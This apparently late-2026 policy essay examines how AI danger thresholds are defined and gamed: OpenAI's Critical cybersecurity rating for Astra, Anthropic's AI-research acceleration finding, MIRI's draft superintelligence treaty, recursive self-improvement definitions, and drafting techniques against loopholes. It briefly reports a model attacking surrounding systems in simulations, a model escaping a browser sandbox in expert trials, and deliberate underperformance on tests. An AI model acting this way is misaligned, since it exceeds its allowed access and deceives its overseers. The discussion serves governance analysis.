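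OpenAI published the formal finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

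This is strong evidence that Astra has dangerous hacking abilities. It is less clear whether Astra meets the written definition, because a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's announcement quotes both parts of the definition but doesn't specify which one Astra met, and its plain-language summary leaves out the phrase about severity. OpenAI chose the stricter rating despite this ambiguity, which suggests that developers don't always read their own thresholds narrowly. A Critical rating has some commercial value because it advertises a powerful model, but OpenAI also delayed the release and limited access to Astra's best hacking abilities.

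The timing made the formal finding cheaper than the framework suggests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts to release Astra |

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By the time it rated Astra Critical, OpenAI had already concluded that its safeguards were good enough, so the rating did not trigger a halt. In February, OpenAI treated Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating. In August, when it could not rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI paused some work without waiting for proof, but it continued smaller-scale work and so did not carry out the halt that the framework describes.

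OpenAI also decided what "adequate" meant. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test that included attempts to trick the model, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework had no passing score for the Critical level.

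It is unclear who inside OpenAI did the groundwork. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's finding about its own future

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training if a model reached certain thresholds, including the one for accelerated research, unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because one executive saw little sense in a unilateral promise "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current policy requires a delay only in special circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

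Outsiders had doubted Anthropic's assessments of research speed for months. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed what the company's February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people have trouble judging how much AI speeds up their work. The report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that readers couldn't see, though METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

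On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

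Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR's estimate looks like the observed doubling that Anthropic said it wasn't relying on, but both statements could be accurate. The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities", while METR measured well-specified tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on messy ones. The baselines may also differ. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research during part of METR's comparison period, the acceleration relative to the period without AI help would be more than twofold.

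Readers can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up their own research. This is a serious concern, since the threshold treats the ability to speed up AI research as dangerous. It also means that stronger evidence of crossing the threshold is harder to justify publishing. METR's published estimate gives the public more than Anthropic's word, but they still have to trust someone who has seen the redacted evidence.

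Because the policy said "observe or expect", Anthropic could announce a finding without conceding anything about the models it was already selling. The wording also meant the policy applied earlier than one that required proof. Anthropic had a legal reason to be candid as well, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The finding no longer required the company to stop training, which probably made it easier to announce. If so, weakening the consequence of crossing a threshold can make a company more honest about having crossed it, but it also makes the announcement matter less.

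The finding does change one procedure. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report covers models past this threshold and is too redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Before then, outside review was mostly Anthropic's choice, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand it. A developer that wrongly concluded its models were below the threshold could therefore have avoided the review most likely to correct the mistake.

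### Who else could decide?

| Who decides | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | Gains or loses from the finding | Chooses what to release, above a legal minimum |
| Embedded assessors | Internal staff and data, on terms the company accepts | No share in the sales, but they need the company's cooperation | Their own reports, with redactions |
| A government institute | Mostly voluntary before release | No commercial stake, but political pressure | Depends on the government and its agreements with the company |
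| A court | Can compel evidence | Strongest | Judgments are normally public, some evidence is not |

Companies have the most information, and they can act within hours. OpenAI announced its provisional finding about Astra the day after reaching it. No outside body currently works at that speed, so the company will probably always have to make the first decision, and the harder problem is deciding who can correct it.

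In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

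METR has less power over AI companies than a bank examiner has over banks. A bank examiner works for an agency that can fine the bank or order it to change its behaviour. METR can publish that a company has misjudged its models, but it can't raise a rating or stop a training run. It also works with both companies, and it says that AI developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. If an assessor embarrassed one developer, others might be less willing to work with it. Anthropic tries to limit such pressure in its policy by ruling out reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But the policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is one that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, and that wording would not exclude a reviewer that gets most of its income from them.

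A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its next contract, but before release it often sees only what they agree to show it. When Astra came out, Brockman said that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review is voluntary and explicitly not an approval, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. So neither the US government nor the Commission could have forced OpenAI to rate Astra Critical during training.

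A court could order Anthropic to produce the documents it redacted and question the people who made the finding under oath. But a judge applying SB 53 would ask whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could win even if its model was dangerous. The attorney general would have to bring the claim, and a ruling could take years, as it did for Auris Health's shareholders. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra in about nine months, so a judgment on the first model might arrive after the company had retired it and rewritten the disputed clause.

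## How would an international agreement define superintelligence?

No state attorney general or European regulator can stop a foreign government from training a dangerous model at home, so several organisations have proposed limits that countries would adopt together. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty in fifteen articles with a commentary. OpenAI made two looser proposals in autumn 2026.

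| Proposal | What it counts | What it forbids | What it exempts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Training compute and chips | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that would undermine the limits | Uses approved as safe, and running existing models | An international body, American and Chinese inspectors, and intelligence agencies |
| OpenAI's standards, September 2026 | Progress in automating AI research, and incidents | Nothing directly | Whatever each government chooses | Governments that adopt the standards |
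| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | How well a model predicts text | Passing an agreed level without enough safeguards | None proposed | Not specified |

### A ban that counts operations

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Read literally, this would exclude a system that surpassed everyone at engineering, war and persuasion but wrote mediocre poetry. MIRI's draft instead defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This would cover such a system, but nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition.

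The draft doesn't require such a test. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". In practice, the number of operations therefore determines whether an unauthorised project counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. START I and the EU's AI Act also base presumptions on measurements, but they let the owner or developer submit evidence to the contrary. The draft provides only for permission in advance. If a national health service trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission, the treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft would then allow members to sabotage or even bomb the project as a last resort.

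The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the 10^24 limit, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had already been trained above that limit by mid-2025. Since anyone can download many of these models, the draft doesn't try to ban their use, but it bans training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

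Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a developer could try to lower its count by arguing that an 8-bit operation is only half an operation. The draft prevents this by counting both raw operations and their 16-bit equivalents, then using the higher total. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations would equal 0.75 × 10^24 16-bit operations, but it would count as 1.5 × 10^24 and be illegal.

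The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could train an old model a hundred times with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each and never need approval. It counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so if an old, very large model wrote the training text for a new, small one, the computation used to write it would not count. If training the new model took more than 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would see its data and could object, but nobody reviews smaller runs.

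### Sixteen chips

The draft also requires owners to keep every large group of AI chips, or "covered chip cluster", in a declared and monitored facility. A group is covered if its processing power or memory exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job.

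Scher and colleagues set the limit on unmonitored chips at 16 H100s partly to fit the training limits. They calculate that someone with that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the level that is banned.

The memory limit makes a large difference for some chips. Nvidia's H20, for example, has little processing power but 96 gigabytes of memory. Under the processing limit alone, an owner could keep 106 of them unmonitored. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes reduces that to 13, because 14 would have 1,344 gigabytes.

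The same limit could cover harmless equipment. An internet café with 54 gaming computers, each with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, would have 1,296 gigabytes of graphics memory in one place. Whether the café counted would depend on the definition of an "AI chip", which the draft leaves to an annex. The current wording includes graphics processors and may include other hardware that people can repurpose for AI.

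Someone could also spread the chips across many sites. If 100 sites with 16 H100s each trained one model together without losing any speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. At a tenth of that efficiency, they would take about ten weeks. The definition covers this arrangement because the chips work together on a job, and Article V forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid monitoring. But Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to locate, so the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites, protects whistleblowers, and calls for governments to watch chip sales.

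### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers would need one eighty-first as many after four years. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22, and the chip limit from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, which is about the processing power of a good gaming computer.

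Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November 2026 that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

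Article VIII therefore restricts work on better AI chips, as well as research that would "significantly" increase the abilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically" reduce the computation they need. Research for a particular application, such as drug discovery, remains allowed if it doesn't advance general abilities. These criteria bring back the vagueness that the numbers were supposed to remove. For example, a drug company might invent a training method that works just as well for language models and describe it as pharmaceutical research. A division of the treaty's technical body would rule on such cases, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea but argue that a limit on computation would not last without a ban.

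The draft lets companies keep running their existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially on their own. That assumption is already out of date. By November 2026, METR estimated that AI's help accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A treaty signed now on these terms would ban both humans and AI from improving training methods, but models capable of AI research would still be running in data centres, and inspectors would have to know what they were working on to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

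### Who can change the numbers, and who can refuse

The draft allows much faster changes than the EU or California does. The head of its technical body can change the training limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus.

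If a discovery made the 10^24 limit too high, the head could lower it the same day, but either country could restore the old limit a month later by refusing to agree. A government whose developers were about to benefit from the discovery would have a reason to refuse. The consensus rule also prevents either country from permanently relaxing the limits without the other.

The agreement covers military sites, but Article VII allows "differentiated" checks, under which sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies own large computers for purposes unrelated to AI and wouldn't accept ordinary inspections. They admit that different treatment could make the agreement seem unfair. Such treatment would also give a government a reason to transfer a data centre to its defence ministry,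 as the Soviet Union transferred tanks to its navy.

The rules for inspecting suspicious undeclared sites are weaker, because an inspection needs the council's consensus and the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Each country could apparently also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence agencies as an independent check, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned.

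Countries that don't sign would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored computing power from members. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as an incentive to join, and expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

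The draft would also let members use force against non-members, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Members would promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind the non-member under attack.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026), OpenAI asks the United States to lead work on international standards for frontier AI, including recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is a process rather than a finished model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, explains that OpenAI uses RSI to mean AI doing a growing share of the work needed to build the next models. RSI in this sense is a matter of degree and has already begun. But OpenAI also wrote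 that "fully autonomous" RSI "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

Other definitions set different thresholds. Fortune describes RSI as AI designing and building the next generation of models "with little human intervention". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, calls the growing use of AI in research "AI R&D automation" and reserves RSI for full automation, with no human intervention. The table applies these definitions to two imaginary laboratories.

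| Definition of RSI | AI does 90% of the work and people choose the questions | AI does all the work and one person clicks "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes on more of the work (Constantin on OpenAI's usage) | Yes | Yes |
| Little human intervention (Fortune) | Arguable | Yes |
| No human intervention (AI Security Institute) | No | No, read literally |

A company could easily avoid a ban that used the strictest definition by hiring someone to click the button, while the loosest definition would already cover every leading developer.

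The word "self" causes a separate problem, which is the subject of Salvaggio's essay. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) describes RSI in terms of systems that can "autonomously enhance their own capabilities". Like Schuett's wording, this covers a chess program that improves by playing itself. It could also exclude a model that designs a more capable successor without changing itself.

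In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations could ask, for instance, whether a model can start a training run without permission or change the tests that its successor must pass. Inspectors could check such permissions more easily than they could calculate AI's share of development work. But a company could still get around the rule by giving a person the formal power to refuse the model's requests and no time to review them.

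OpenAI's proposed standards would cover how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to report incidents. But they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them. A government could therefore exempt its military or ignore the standards. If the standards measured research progress directly, efficiency gains and dispersed training would be less of a problem than for MIRI's draft, but a developer could still hide a project from anyone who relied on its reports.

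In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs*. In July 2026 Altman called for an American-led forum that would share technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the technology would reward countries for joining, but the forum would do little to restrain a country that could build its own models.

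### A limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each agreed level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

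The proposed measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested the week before. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and each gives the whole of it a probability of 2^-60. One divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25:

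2^(60/20) = 8, but 2^(60/25) ≈ 5.3

The second model looks much better although it predicts the passage no more accurately. Drafters could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on which text to use. O'Shei objects that skill at predicting text is a poor guide to what a model will do with access to real tools.

Perplexity does have advantages over compute. A model's perplexity reflects what it has learned, even if a new method halves the computation it needs or its training is spread across a hundred buildings. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, which they can't do for most abilities. But much of the recent progress in AI comes from later training on tasks, and a limit on perplexity could miss it because this training can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting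 ordinary text.

Next-token prediction is also an odd way to compare AI with people, because humans are bad at it and even small language models have long been better. By this measure AI passed people years ago, so the parties would have to choose a limit for some other reason. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which someone would have to judge. The reference to growing human abilities could also be gamed. If a person working with an AI assistant counts as a more able human, each better assistant could justify a higher limit.

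Constantin notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But companies that joined an agreement could still fall behind if others stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

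### What the United States and China have said

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported this under the headline *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Commerce Department calls existing Nvidia products "super intelligence chips", so an American official who uses the term may mean only advanced AI. If a treaty banned "superintelligence" without defining it, one side could think it had banned a future danger while the other thought it had banned current products.

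Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

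None of these phrases came with a public definition, and each appears in one side's account rather than a joint text. They also differ in meaning. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. China's phrase also isn't limited to military uses, so it could rule out fully automated AI research, which Bessent's would not.

The United States and China have been more precise before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer in either country could tell which decision they meant, although they set up no inspections.

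## How could a definition be written so that it is harder to game?

General AI is hard to measure however it is defined, but a drafter can decide what happens when a measurement is wrong and how much a company gains by influencing it. Several drafting techniques do this, and most have already appeared in a contract, treaty or bill.

### A number that the developer can rebut

A rebuttable presumption, such as START I's for large aircraft or the EU's for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, removes the incentive for secrecy, because the presumption stands unless the developer provides evidence against it. The drafter still has to decide who judges that evidence.

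The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a predecessor of SB 53, at first let developers exempt their own models before training them. Under the April 2024 draft, a developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked dangerous abilities. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing the training and did not run the model until it complied.

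This would have required very little work from the state, since no official had to approve anything. But the developer would have been predicting the scores of a model that did not exist yet, and it would have gained from predicting low ones. The threat of a perjury charge can deter a developer from lying, but not from sincerely predicting scores that are too low. The version that the California Legislature passed in August had no such exemption.

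Allowing a rebuttal also brings back the problem of deliberate underperformance, because a developer above the threshold wants its model to do badly on the test. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) note that a drafter can let the developer, an outside body or the regulator decide on an exemption, and can make it permanent or temporary. A one-year exemption granted by a regulator that runs its own tests would be the hardest to game, but it would also need the most staff.

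### "And" and "or"

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, a law ought to cover ten. A compute threshold misses two of the ten and wrongly covers nine of the other ninety. A test score has the same error rates, but its mistakes are independent of the threshold's. The table shows the average results.

| Definition | Missed triggers | False triggers | What a developer has to change to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
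| Compute alone | 2 | 9 | Compute |
| Compute **and** test score | 3.6 | 0.9 | Either one |
| Compute **or** test score | 0.4 | 17.1 | Both |

Replacing "and" with "or" prevents about three misses and adds about sixteen false triggers, so it is worth doing if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false trigger. Real measures would be wrong in some of the same cases, which would make the differences smaller.

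The last column applies to a company that wants to stay outside the definition. A company that wants to be inside it, as OpenAI might have wanted to be under its 2019 licence, would prefer conditions joined by "or", because it would need to meet only one of them.

California's April draft covered a model if it either took more than 10^26 operations to train or was likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The August version dropped the performance test and added a cost test, so a newly trained model had to both exceed the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, critics had expected falling computing costs to bring more and more models under the law.

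The cost test addressed the critics' objections but would have given developers a way to avoid the law. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million. At that price, a developer could have used 1.8 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025, covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered a smaller model distilled from such a model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation test closed a loophole that the EU's guidelines leave open. But the amended law has the same scope as California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE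 Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so it no longer includes that test.

### Steps instead of a cliff

A developer facing €20 million of duties at a single threshold would pay up to €20 million to stay below it. If four thresholds each added €5 million of duties instead, a developer just above one of them would pay no more than €5 million to get below it, so some changes to a model would no longer be worth making.

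Arnold and Bernardo also recommend tiers for a political reason. Legislators often argue about a threshold because of its effect on one group, such as start-ups. Giving that group lighter duties can settle the argument without moving the threshold.

Adding tiers creates more boundaries to dispute, and companies' products may cluster at each one, as Japanese cars did at the steps in the fuel economy standards. A sliding scale has no steps, but it works only for obligations that can vary in amount, such as fees. It doesn't suit a duty to report accidents, because a partial report wouldn't be useful.

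### Revisions and end dates

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The final version of SB 1047 ordered a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year from 2027, though Arnold and Bernardo complain that it allowed no updates except an adjustment for inflation. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

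Another flaw was that the bill's revision clause let the agency change the number of operations but not the $100 million. A new model had to exceed both to be covered, so lowering the number of operations could not have brought in a model that cost $100 million or less to train. A revision clause has to cover every threshold that can exclude a model.

Companies find it hard to plan around a number that may change, and they worry that an agency will stretch a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that would allow updates only to cover the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. California's SB 53 similarly requires its reviewers to recommend changes that keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

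Drafters can also define the frontier relative to other models, so that it moves without an amendment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold in its own proposal but concedes that time-based thresholds have problems too. But under any relative definition, a developer needs to know how good its competitors' models are before it can tell whether the law applies to it.

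A fixed end date needs no test, and neither party can influence it. According to Reuters, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be 10% growth in the world economy. Neither party could fake that growth, but it might come many years after AGI, or not at all.

Adding an end date to a vague trigger limits how much money is at stake in a dispute over the trigger. If a developer pays a partner $4 billion a year until AGI or the end of 2030, whichever comes first, a finding of AGI at the start of 2027 would save it $16 billion. The same finding at the start of 2030 would save it only $4 billion. But people can game a date too. A developer whose partner has rights to every model finished by the end of 2032 has a reason to delay finishing its best model until January 2033.

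### Catching tricks that nobody listed

Lawmakers can close loopholes one at a time. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to build a stronger model without crossing a compute threshold, and propose a correction for each:

- **Fine-tuning:** count the compute once it exceeds 15% of what the original training took.
- **Reusing another model**, for example by distillation: assume that this saved up to nine-tenths of the compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^26.
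- **Expanding a smaller model:** assume a saving of 20% to 76%.
- **More computation at the time of use:** include it in the count. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can replace about 99% of the training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing compute threshold that attached a duty to the last technique.

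A general anti-avoidance clause requires the authority to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the law, so it covers tricks that nobody has anticipated. Britain has had such a rule for taxes since 2013, but it applies only to schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The Auris contract included a similar promise not to act "with the intention of avoiding" a payment.

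The weakness of a clause against deliberate avoidance is that someone has to prove the developer's purpose. If a company split one training run between two new subsidiaries, a judge could infer that it did so to avoid the definition. But a developer that used distillation could give an honest commercial reason, and the clause would probably not apply. Counting more of what a project spends avoids the question of motive. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of it, including discarded branches of training, because a narrower count would let developers leave out large parts of their work.

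### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely base a law's coverage on companies rather than models. Their sample clause applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

Some argue that a model is a poor unit for a law to regulate. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Some dangers don't come from a model, for example when a company fails to protect a secret training method from foreign spies. Laws about models also have to define a "new" model, which is hard when developers keep adjusting and combining old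 ones. A law about companies can instead require regular reports on whatever systems the company has.

In their view, a trigger that refers directly to dangerous abilities would have a worse effect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company already covered because of its spending gains less by not looking.

The most obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for instance by looking at who controls a bank or by holding owners responsible for a sham company. They expect a bad-faith split to be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

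They concede that they have no "very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to systems behind the frontier, built by companies that spend far less. If a cheap model could help someone build a biological weapon, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss it. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

Arnold and Bernardo instead prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special challenges come from the models, whose creators vary considerably. They also think a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because more training still improves a model however long it reasons afterwards. However, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which counts against this second argument.

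The sample clause is also vague about which spending counts. It defines the research as work aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which brings back the comparison with humans that makes AGI so hard to define. A company spending close to the $1 billion threshold could argue that part of its budget went to narrower systems. The vagueness matters only near the threshold, because a company spending $10 billion would gain nothing from that argument.

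Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law.

### Two model clauses

Here is a clause for a licence that changes at AGI. The two companies choose the examiner together before they sign.

> The Licensee's rights become non-exclusive on 31 December 2032 or on the AGI Date, whichever comes first. The AGI Date is the day on which the Examiner certifies that one Developer system, running only the software in Schedule 1, did at least 80% of the sealed tasks in Schedule 2 as well as the median professional and at no greater cost. Either party may request one examination a year. The Developer must submit its most capable system, even if it does not sell that system. The Examiner's finding is final. From the AGI Date, the Licensee's 20% share of the Developer's revenue falls by five percentage points a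 year.

A statute that imposes safety duties could read as follows.

> (1) A company is a covered developer if it and its affiliates (a) spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year, (b) have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or (c) control a system that the Agency finds as capable as the leading systems of a year earlier. (2) A covered developer must test all its systems, including those it uses only internally, for the dangers in Schedule 1, and report the results every three months. (3) The Agency may exempt a company for one year if the Agency's own tests show that none of its systems poses those dangers. The duties apply until the Agency grants an exemption. (4) The Agency must review every figure in this section each year, and may change a figure only to keep the most dangerous systems covered. (5) The Agency must disregard any arrangement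 whose main purpose is to avoid this section.

The licence requires both of its conditions, quality and cost, to be met, while the statute requires only one of its three. They differ because mistakes harm different people. If the licence changes too early, the licensee loses roughly what the developer would have lost from an equally late change, and the companies can adjust the price to reflect the risk. They most need an answer that both will accept, so the clause uses a fixed test and makes the finding final, even though the test may be a poor measure of AGI.

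If an AI system attacks the grid, people who had no part in the negotiations could lose power in winter. Suppose the reports required by the statute cost a company $2 million, and one in fifty systems that the definition misses goes on to cause $1 billion of damage. A missed system would then cost $20 million on average, ten times as much as a false trigger, and most of that cost would fall on people outside the negotiations. The statute therefore accepts more false triggers and leaves more to the Agency's judgement.

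### Four test cases

In each of these invented cases, the company is also the Developer under the licence.

| Case | Licence clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up spends $60 million and 3 × 10^25 operations on a model that equals the leaders' | Decides correctly, perhaps months late | Misses the model until the Agency tests it |
| A company spends $1.5 billion and 2 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre model | Correctly doesn't change | Covers the company until it gets an exemption |
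| A company combines 40 small models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, into one strong system | Depends on Schedule 1 | Covers a big spender at once, others only after a finding |
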